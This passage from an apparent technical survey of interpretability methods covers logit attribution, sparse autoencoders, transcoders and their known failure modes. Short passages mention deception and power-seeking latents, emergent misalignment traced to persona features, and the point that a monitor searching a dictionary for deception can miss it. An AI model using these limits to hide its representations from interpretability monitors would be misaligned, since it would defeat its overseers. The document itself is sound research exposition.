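### Credit for output that later heads erase

A vocabulary projection of a single component's output can misrepresent what the component does. Direct logit attribution scores a component by what it writes, whether or not that output survives to the last layer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes attention heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads have written. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that models free up space in the residual stream this way.

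Suppose an early head in the toy model adds (0, 2, 0), and a later head reads this and adds (0, −2, 0). Direct attribution assigns the early head +2 for "Paris" and the later one −2. The total is correct, but it looks as if one head promotes "Paris" and the other suppresses it, when the later head is only removing what the early head wrote. A head between them may have used that information for something else. The logit lens would show "Paris" rising and then falling, which someone could easily mistake for the model suppressing a correct answer.

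One way to catch this is to track how much of the early head's output is still in the stream. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* proposes a measure of erasure called the projection ratio. A simple calculation of this kind, with $c$ for the early head's output and $h$ for the stream at a later point, is

$$\frac{h \cdot c}{c \cdot c}$$

If the stream contains nothing else in that direction, the ratio is 1 after the early head writes its output and 0 after the later head erases that output.

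Ablation tests the early head's causal effect. If a researcher removes that head's output and reruns the later layers, the later head has nothing to erase, and the logit for "Paris" does not change. Direct attribution would have predicted a drop of 2. Such a mismatch shows that later components react to the early head, but it could also arise if they compensate for its absence by promoting "Paris" themselves.

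To tell these explanations apart, the researcher can leave the early head's output in the stream and hide it only from the later head. If the later head was erasing that output, its −2 contribution disappears and "Paris" finishes 2 points higher. If the later head was suppressing "Paris" for some other reason, the −2 remains.

Applying the J-lens to the early head's output should also reduce the problem, because the Jacobian includes the later head's response. In the toy example, a nudge of 1 towards "Paris" causes the later head to add −1, so the J-lens would show that the early head has no net effect on "Paris".

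## How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the hidden states, so it can have a direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write, or for a pattern that nobody has a word for. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer they want to study and leave the language model unchanged.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of activations, one for each latent:

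$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction. The encoder takes its dot product with the hidden state and adds a bias, and the ReLU function sets negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the decoder directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its latent's activation:

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

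Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term, the squared reconstruction error, doesn't make the activations sparse by itself, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same state in infinitely many ways, most of which use a little of every direction. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, so training favours reconstructions that use few latents. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The decoder directions must also have a fixed length of 1, or training could shrink the penalty by making every activation tiny and every direction long.

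The toy model's state (2, 1, 0), for which the logit lens ranked "France" first, can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose an SAE has four latents, its encoder has a bias of −0.2 and uses the same vectors as its decoder, and the decoder has no bias.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, −0.8, 0) |
| Dot product with (2, 1, 0) | 2.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
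| After the bias | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Activation | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The reconstruction is 2.0 × A + 0.2 × D, or (1.72, 1.04, 0). The squared error is 0.28² + 0.04² = 0.08, which is 1.6% of the state's squared length of 5. This is a good reconstruction, but someone still has to find out what A and D stand for, for example by looking at the texts that activate them.

Finding the best sparse combination exactly is computationally intractable, so the encoder approximates it with a single matrix multiplication. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose this simple method partly because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's MLP layers.

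The SAE is trained without the model's output, so its latents could track patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. But if changing a latent affects the output in the expected way, the effect is independent evidence for the latent, because training didn't select for it.

Bricken and colleagues tried training a language model with sparse neurons from the start, which might seem simpler than using an SAE, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this using a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability between two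 tokens, and its loss is only ln 2, or 0.69. Next-token training therefore favours mixing features in one neuron. The squared error in an SAE's loss doesn't necessarily favour mixing.

### From L1 to TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty increases with a latent's activation, even though sparsity depends only on whether the latent is active. In the toy example, 2.2 × A + 0.4 × D would rebuild the state exactly. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, this reconstruction has a loss of 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.04. The version in the table, with both activations 0.2 lower, has a smaller loss of 0.08 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.96. Training to minimize the loss therefore makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate activations, which is known as shrinkage.

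*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that removing the negative bias would avoid the underestimate but allow false positives, because a latent's dot product with the hidden state is often slightly positive even when its feature is absent. A bias of −0.2 removes these false positives but also subtracts 0.2 from every genuine activation, since with ReLU the same bias affects both whether a latent is active and how strongly.

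TopK separates the two decisions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This avoids the shrinkage caused by the penalty, and researchers can choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. Without the bias, TopK with $k = 2$ rebuilds the toy state exactly, while with $k = 1$ it loses D and has an error of 0.16. In the paper's tests, TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU with the same number of active latents, and the advantage grew with scale. However, TopK allows the same number of latents for every hidden state, regardless of how much the state contains.

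JumpReLU removes this restriction by giving each latent a threshold $\theta$ of its own:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Activations above the threshold keep their full size. The L0 penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, regardless of how active they are. In the toy example, leaving out D adds 0.16 to the error, so D is worth including only if $\lambda$ is below 0.16.

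The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in it usually does not affect whether a latent is active, so the training algorithm has no gradient to follow. But the average loss over a large sample does change smoothly, since a few hidden states always fall close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from the hidden states that fall within a narrow window around the threshold.

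On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as accurate as TopK's at the same sparsity, and often slightly more accurate. Randomly chosen latents from the two methods were about equally easy to interpret. Both methods produced some latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens. These tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

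Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead latents, which have stopped activating. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without preventive measures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the reconstruction error left by the active ones.

### What the dictionaries contain

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer, rather than on its residual stream, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One of these latents responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second model, identical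 except for its random starting weights, had a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The neuron that best matched the Arabic-script latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. No single vocabulary entry would represent Arabic script either, because the tokeniser often splits an Arabic letter into two fragments. Bricken and colleagues chose this latent, and similar ones for Hebrew, DNA sequences and encoded data, because such text is easy to recognise automatically. These examples show that very specific latents exist, but not how common they are.

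Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently arrived at the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2025), by Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, cites both works as evidence that learned directions are easier to interpret than a model's own coordinates.

Researchers did not yet know whether the method would work on large models when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and each dictionary's reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, which left around 12 million in use.

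One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to transport links. The passages that activated it most strongly included a rail bridge, a tunnel under San Francisco Bay and an aqueduct in Wales, so it was not responding to any single word. Many latents responded to the same idea in several languages, and some responded to both an idea and its instances, such as a general discussion of security flaws and code that contained one. Rarer concepts generally appeared only in larger dictionaries.

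Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, flattery and power-seeking, and could change the model's behaviour by altering them. They warn against reading too much into these findings, since a model needs to represent lying to understand a story about a liar. An active deception latent is therefore not enough to show that the model is deceiving anyone.

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on hidden states from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They also tested SAEs more systematically, by checking whether any single latent could perform each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language. Single latents did substantially better than single coordinates of the residual stream, and larger dictionaries generally did better than smaller ones. But when they replaced GPT-4's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions,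 GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute, so the dictionary evidently missed some of what GPT-4 uses.

### Dictionaries that anyone can use

Outside researchers can't apply an SAE to Claude or GPT-4 because they have no access to the hidden states. OpenAI published a viewer for its GPT-4 latents but released usable SAEs only for open models. Most independent work therefore uses SAEs for models with public weights.

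The most extensive set of dictionaries is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes JumpReLU dictionaries for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer. These have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. Four depths in each model also have residual-stream dictionaries with a million latents. An extra penalty on very frequent latents eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

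Each dictionary has a second version for the chat-tuned model. The researchers made it by training the original SAE further on the chat model's replies, which is quicker than starting again and makes the two versions directly comparable. They also fine-tuned a few SAEs to preserve the model's output as well as its hidden states, which partly addresses the problem of latents that the model doesn't use. Neuronpedia's online demo, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lets visitors explore latents from the 27-billion-parameter chat model without running code.

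By October 2026, public dictionaries of a related kind, called transcoders, were also available for Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen 3 models, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). In the forum post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues write that their team has given lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. They are more interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour and trace computations.

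### Tracing a computation from step to step

An SAE describes one layer at a time, much as a lens does. Readings from two layers don't show whether a latent in the first caused a latent in the second, and separately trained dictionaries share no entries. Lawson and colleagues tried to make layers comparable by training one SAE on all layers at once. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, since information persists in the residual stream. But for any one token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. They suspected that the directions were drifting between layers, so they applied the tuned lens's correction before encoding, but the pattern remained.

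Transcoders take a different approach. An SAE rebuilds its own input, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output from a few active latents:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each latent works like a rule, in which the encoder direction determines what the latent responds to and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the stream. If one uses transcoders in place of the MLPs and holds attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed, the direct effect of one latent on a later one at the same token position is simply

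$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $e_j$ is the later latent's encoder direction. Suppose latent A from the toy example belonged to a transcoder and was active at 2.0, and a later latent had the encoder direction (0, 1, 0). A would contribute 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 to it, whatever other latents were active. A real MLP in between would make this impossible to calculate so simply, because its response to A depends on everything else in its input.

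An attribution graph combines these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes include the latents that are active on the prompt, and its edges are their direct effects on one another and on the output. Most nodes and edges have little influence on the predicted token, so an algorithm removes them to leave a graph small enough to read. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

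On the Dallas question, a lens showed "Texas" at two positions, and it took edits to find out which copy the model used to look up the capital. An attribution graph could suggest which one, with a path from a Texas latent at "Dallas" to the logit for "Austin". But the graph would describe a version of the model in which transcoders have replaced the MLPs, so the path would still need testing on the original. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it couldn't explain why an attention head attended to "Dallas".

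It is therefore important that a transcoder imitates the MLP well. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, transcoders harmed Gemma 2 2B's predictions more than SAEs trained on the MLP output did. The researchers couldn't tell whether transcoders scale badly or their implementation had an error. Gemma Scope 2 makes the imitation more accurate by adding a linear shortcut from the transcoder's input to its output, which handles the linear part of the MLP's computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* raises a different doubt, arguing that many transcoder latents merely reproduce the MLP's own neurons.

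A feature may also build up over several layers, and a graph would then show a chain of near-duplicates. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this by letting a latent read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. On a test prompt with Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues needed fewer latents with cross-layer transcoders than with ordinary ones to account for the same share of the influence on the output. But cross-layer transcoders are larger. In a 36-layer model, ordinary transcoders need 36 sets of decoder directions, while a cross-layer transcoder needs 666, one for each pair of reading and writing layers. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

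### What a dictionary costs

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for GPT-4. The tuned lens, by comparison, needs about 66 million tokens per layer and the J-lens 128,000.

A single researcher can still train SAEs for small models. Lawson and colleagues trained most of theirs in 12 to 24 hours on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 3090, and the largest in up to three days on one A100, a data-centre chip. The largest transformers they used had only a few billion parameters, but each SAE covered every layer, which takes about as much computation as training a separate SAE for each layer.

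The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder grows faster than the size of its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues note that compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, and larger dictionaries also need more steps. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training on GPT-4's activations grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Ten times as many latents would therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times the compute.

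The dictionaries are large too. For hidden states of 2,880 numbers, as in gpt-oss-120b, an SAE with a million latents would have about 6 billion weights for a single layer, compared with 8 million for a tuned lens. Storing the training data is also a problem. At two bytes per number, a billion of these hidden states would take 5.8 terabytes for one layer and 207 terabytes for all 36. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives totals of about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters for the whole release, which covers five models and several places in each layer.

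## How far sparse autoencoder features can be trusted

An SAE's training doesn't guarantee that its latents are the features the model uses. Several groups have tested how much the two differ, mostly on small open models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers test whether an SAE misses information the model uses by replacing a hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction of it and letting the model finish its computation. They often report the result as loss recovered. A score of 1 means the model predicts text as well as it does with the original hidden state, and 0 means it predicts no better than with the hidden state set to zero.

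*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) reports the percentage of loss recovered by eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. The smallest had 768 latents, as many as the hidden state has dimensions, and recovered 91.5%. The largest had 98,304 latents, 128 times as many, and recovered 98.0%, which closed about three quarters of the gap left by the smallest.

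Even a score of 98% is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline is the model's loss with the hidden state set to zero, which makes its predictions much worse. Suppose a model's loss is normally 3 nats per token and rises to 13 with the state set to zero. An SAE that recovers 98% of the difference leaves the loss at 3.2, which raises perplexity by 22%. A high score is therefore compatible with the large drop in effective compute that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4.

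An SAE's reconstruction can leave out whole concepts. Leask and colleagues added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE usually improved it, so they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. One latent in the 1,536-latent SAE responded to "make sure" and had no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE. When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 above its usual level, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

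A good reconstruction can also come from the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, like features in real text. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

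Features interfere with each other more in this test than in a real model. By the rough formula for interference, 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce a stray signal of $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 45% of the real one. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it would be 26%. The exact recovery rates may therefore be too low, but the experiment still shows that high explained variance doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the true features.

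### Concepts that split, merge and develop holes

Larger dictionaries recover more of the loss, but they divide concepts differently. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent in a small SAE often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which they called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an SAE with separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". This kind of splitting does little harm, because a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

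Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem, which they named feature absorption. They asked Gemma 2 2B to give the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most words beginning with S. It was not active on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe found the first letter in its hidden state. Instead, a latent that responded to variants of "short" was active.

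That second latent represented the first letter in place of the main one. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers removed the part of its direction along the probe before ablating it.

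Sparsity explains why this happens. Let $s$ and $w$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, where $s$ represents "starts with S" and $w$ represents whatever else is specific to "short". The hidden state for "short" contains $s + w$. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs two active latents to reconstruct this sum, with a total activation of 2. If the second latent instead points along $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$, it alone can reconstruct $s + w$ with an activation of about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent must then stay off for "short", or the SAE would add $s$ twice. A negative encoder weight on $w$ can keep that latent off.

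The L1 and L0 penalties both favour the second solution, and under TopK it frees a slot for another latent. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so reconstruction error can't be used to detect the problem. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely off and a single other latent clearly dominates.

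Sparsity can also merge independent concepts. A dictionary needs six latents to describe three colours and three shapes separately, and two of them are active for any coloured shape. If it instead has nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to be active. Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

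To check these breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts leave out much of what makes each latent distinct.

A latent may not activate on every text that fits its label, and the label doesn't show the exceptions. Someone monitoring a "German" latent could miss text about Einstein if the Einstein latent already supplies the German component. A list of the German latent's strongest activations would still look consistent, because it leaves out the texts where the latent failed to activate.

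Training can reduce this problem. The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, orders its latents and asks several nested groups to rebuild the hidden state independently. If $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main term of the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2$$

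where $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of group sizes. Suppose "starts with S" belongs to the smallest group and "short" only to a larger one. If the first latent is active on "short", the smallest group misses only $w$ and has a squared error of 1. If it is off, the group misses $s$ as well and the error is 2. Absorption now has a cost.

In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues report much less absorption and merging with the Matryoshka design than with an ordinary SAE of the same sparsity, though reconstruction was slightly worse. As the dictionary grew, the Matryoshka SAEs also maintained or improved their performance on several practical tasks, while other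 designs often got worse.

The improvement doesn't resolve every objection. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that recovered less than a tenth of the true features in the artificial data with rare features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that an ordered dictionary isn't guaranteed to contain the same features from one training run to the next.

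### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE's weights start as random numbers generated from a seed. If the model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, the seed shouldn't matter much. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) provided encouraging early evidence, reporting that its training runs were robust across two seeds.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared the latents of different SAEs. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 30% of latents were shared between two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.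 For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared.

Training more SAEs kept producing new latents. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents looked meaningful. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and other formal language, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.91, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents.

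Some design choices make dictionaries more stable. Overlap was higher with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK. It also rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents in common, but they used ReLU and smaller dictionaries. Switching from L1 to TopK improved reconstruction but apparently made the learned features depend more on chance.

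A latent without a match may still describe something real. For example, language models place the days of the week on a circle. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point on it, and so can the same three rotated by 60 degrees. The closest directions in the two sets have a cosine of 0.5, so none of the latents count as shared under the usual threshold, even though both sets describe the same plane.

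Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Those that almost never reappeared were concentrated in a smaller set of dimensions, which was much the same across SAEs.

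The higher figure doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model and dictionary and compared only decoder directions. They also tested how much the unstable latents matter, which a raw count of shared latents doesn't show. They removed random samples of stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, since unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

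Stable and unstable latents also had different explanations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of those for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone. A latent for a fragment of a word is therefore more likely to be a chance product of one training run than a latent for a kind of phrase is.

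Gerasimov and colleagues then built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often across several runs, and trained them briefly. The new SAEs reconstructed hidden states almost as well as ordinary ones and were more stable. This reduces the seed problem for anyone with enough compute to train several SAEs. However, further training made some of the chosen latents less stable again, which suggests that the unstable directions are useful for reconstruction even if no particular version of them is special.

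### Readable latents from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the natural expectation that an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing would produce latents nobody can interpret. They took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each model's weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the resulting hidden states and had a Llama model label a sample of the latents.

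They scored each label by marking tokens in a text and asking the Llama model whether those tokens were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, but scores fell almost to chance in a control where each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared.

The control suggests that the label scores were similar because they measure whether a description is accurate, and simple descriptions are easy to get right. A random transformer gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token, and the label "active on the word *lion*" will be correct. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised models were mostly tied to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained models, the latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

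The experiment casts doubt on average label scores more than on SAEs. A random network is unlikely to produce anything like Claude 3 Sonnet's latent for transport links. But even if most of a dictionary's latents are interpretable, that is weak evidence that they capture anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for randomised versions of their smallest models, but the difference was smaller in larger models.

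Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the model. In one version, the decoder directions kept their random starting values. In another they could move, but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with where they started. A third version froze the encoder directions. On several standard tests, these restricted SAEs came close to normal ones:

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Normal SAEs |
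|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These SAEs were only partly random, though. Each version still had a trained encoder or decoder, so a latent could learn what to respond to or what to add to the reconstruction. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction also leaves room for learning. A direction of length 1 can keep that cosine and still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, whose direction training can change freely. The results show that learning the rest of the direction barely improves scores on common benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence that normal SAEs have learned nothing meaningful.

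### Simpler methods that do as well

The value vectors that Geva and colleagues projected onto the vocabulary already give every MLP something like an SAE's dictionary. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, treated the neurons as latents and ran them through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They also tried keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

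| | SAE | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Randomised layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the MLP output | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer very limited advantages over the neurons. The table supports this for concept detection and absorption, but their claim about labels needs a qualification, because only the SAE combines good labels with a reasonable reconstruction. The full set of neurons accounts for the whole MLP output, but its labels score only slightly above those for a randomised network. The ten most active neurons have labels almost as good as the SAE's but account for just 16% of the variance. The SAE also did better at separating concepts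 that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues warn that scores on this test are unstable.

One of the researchers also examined 50 randomly chosen features of each kind without knowing where they came from. Of the 50 SAE latents, nine represented broader concepts, six represented surface patterns, and 35 had no clear meaning. For the 50 neurons drawn from the full set, the counts were eight, six and 36. These were one person's judgments from ten passages per feature, but they are much less favorable than the automatic scores.

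The same study found that only 3% of the latents in a transcoder for this layer were nearly parallel to one of the MLP's own value vectors, and 66% were not close to any. The similar scores therefore don't mean that the two methods find the same features. Ye and colleagues couldn't establish whether the transcoder had separated mixed neurons into their true parts or learned features that the MLP doesn't use.

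Detecting a known concept is a stricter test of usefulness because SAEs can be compared with an obvious alternative, a linear probe trained on labelled examples. In the first-letter experiments by Chanin and colleagues, no single SAE latent matched the probe's performance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gave SAEs a better chance by training probes on several latents at once and focusing on difficult conditions, including scarce data, mislabelled examples and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain.

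Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the hidden state did better than probes on SAE latents, and the difference mattered most on prompts unlike those in the training data. This result was one reason the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Researchers had also become interested in using SAEs to control models, but simple baselines beat them at both steering and concept detection on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and ranked them by the accuracy of their labels and by how well their latents steered the model.

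The SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by usefulness for steering had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. This means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no reliable correlation among those with more than 500 active latents.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between steering score and interpretability was about zero. Steering results have thus been disappointing partly because researchers chose latents by their labels. SAE training guarantees neither what a latent responds to nor how it affects the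 output, and these are separate properties.

### Looking for what nobody has named

Most of these practical comparisons start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong use for an SAE. Anyone with labelled examples of harmful prompts can train a probe to detect them, and a dictionary trained without those labels is unlikely to do better. A researcher who doesn't know which property matters has no labels to train on, but can still use an SAE to get a list of candidate properties.

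An SAE can suggest a hypothesis to test, as it did in OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment. Models trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, sometimes begin to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the activity of SAE latents before and after such training. Several of the latents that changed most were associated with badly behaved characters, and steering with one of them could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. Researchers could have used a probe to test the idea of a toxic persona, but only once somebody had thought of it.

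The argument is convincing, and it changes how much the other objections matter. Absorption is a serious flaw in a detector, which has to respond every time the concept appears, but a latent that misses some cases can still point a researcher to the right concept. The OpenAI result also doesn't depend on the dictionary being unique or complete, because steering tested the candidate on the model itself. It doesn't matter much if most latents are trivial, as long as the search can rank them by something relevant, as the comparison before and after training did.

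Discovery remains limited by the features missing from an SAE's dictionary. If a researcher searches an SAE for signs of deception and finds none, the model may still represent deception in a direction that the SAE missed. An SAE trained with another seed or a larger dictionary might have captured it, although SAEs are worst at recovering the rarest features. Searching several dictionaries reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

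## Labelling learned features with the logit lens

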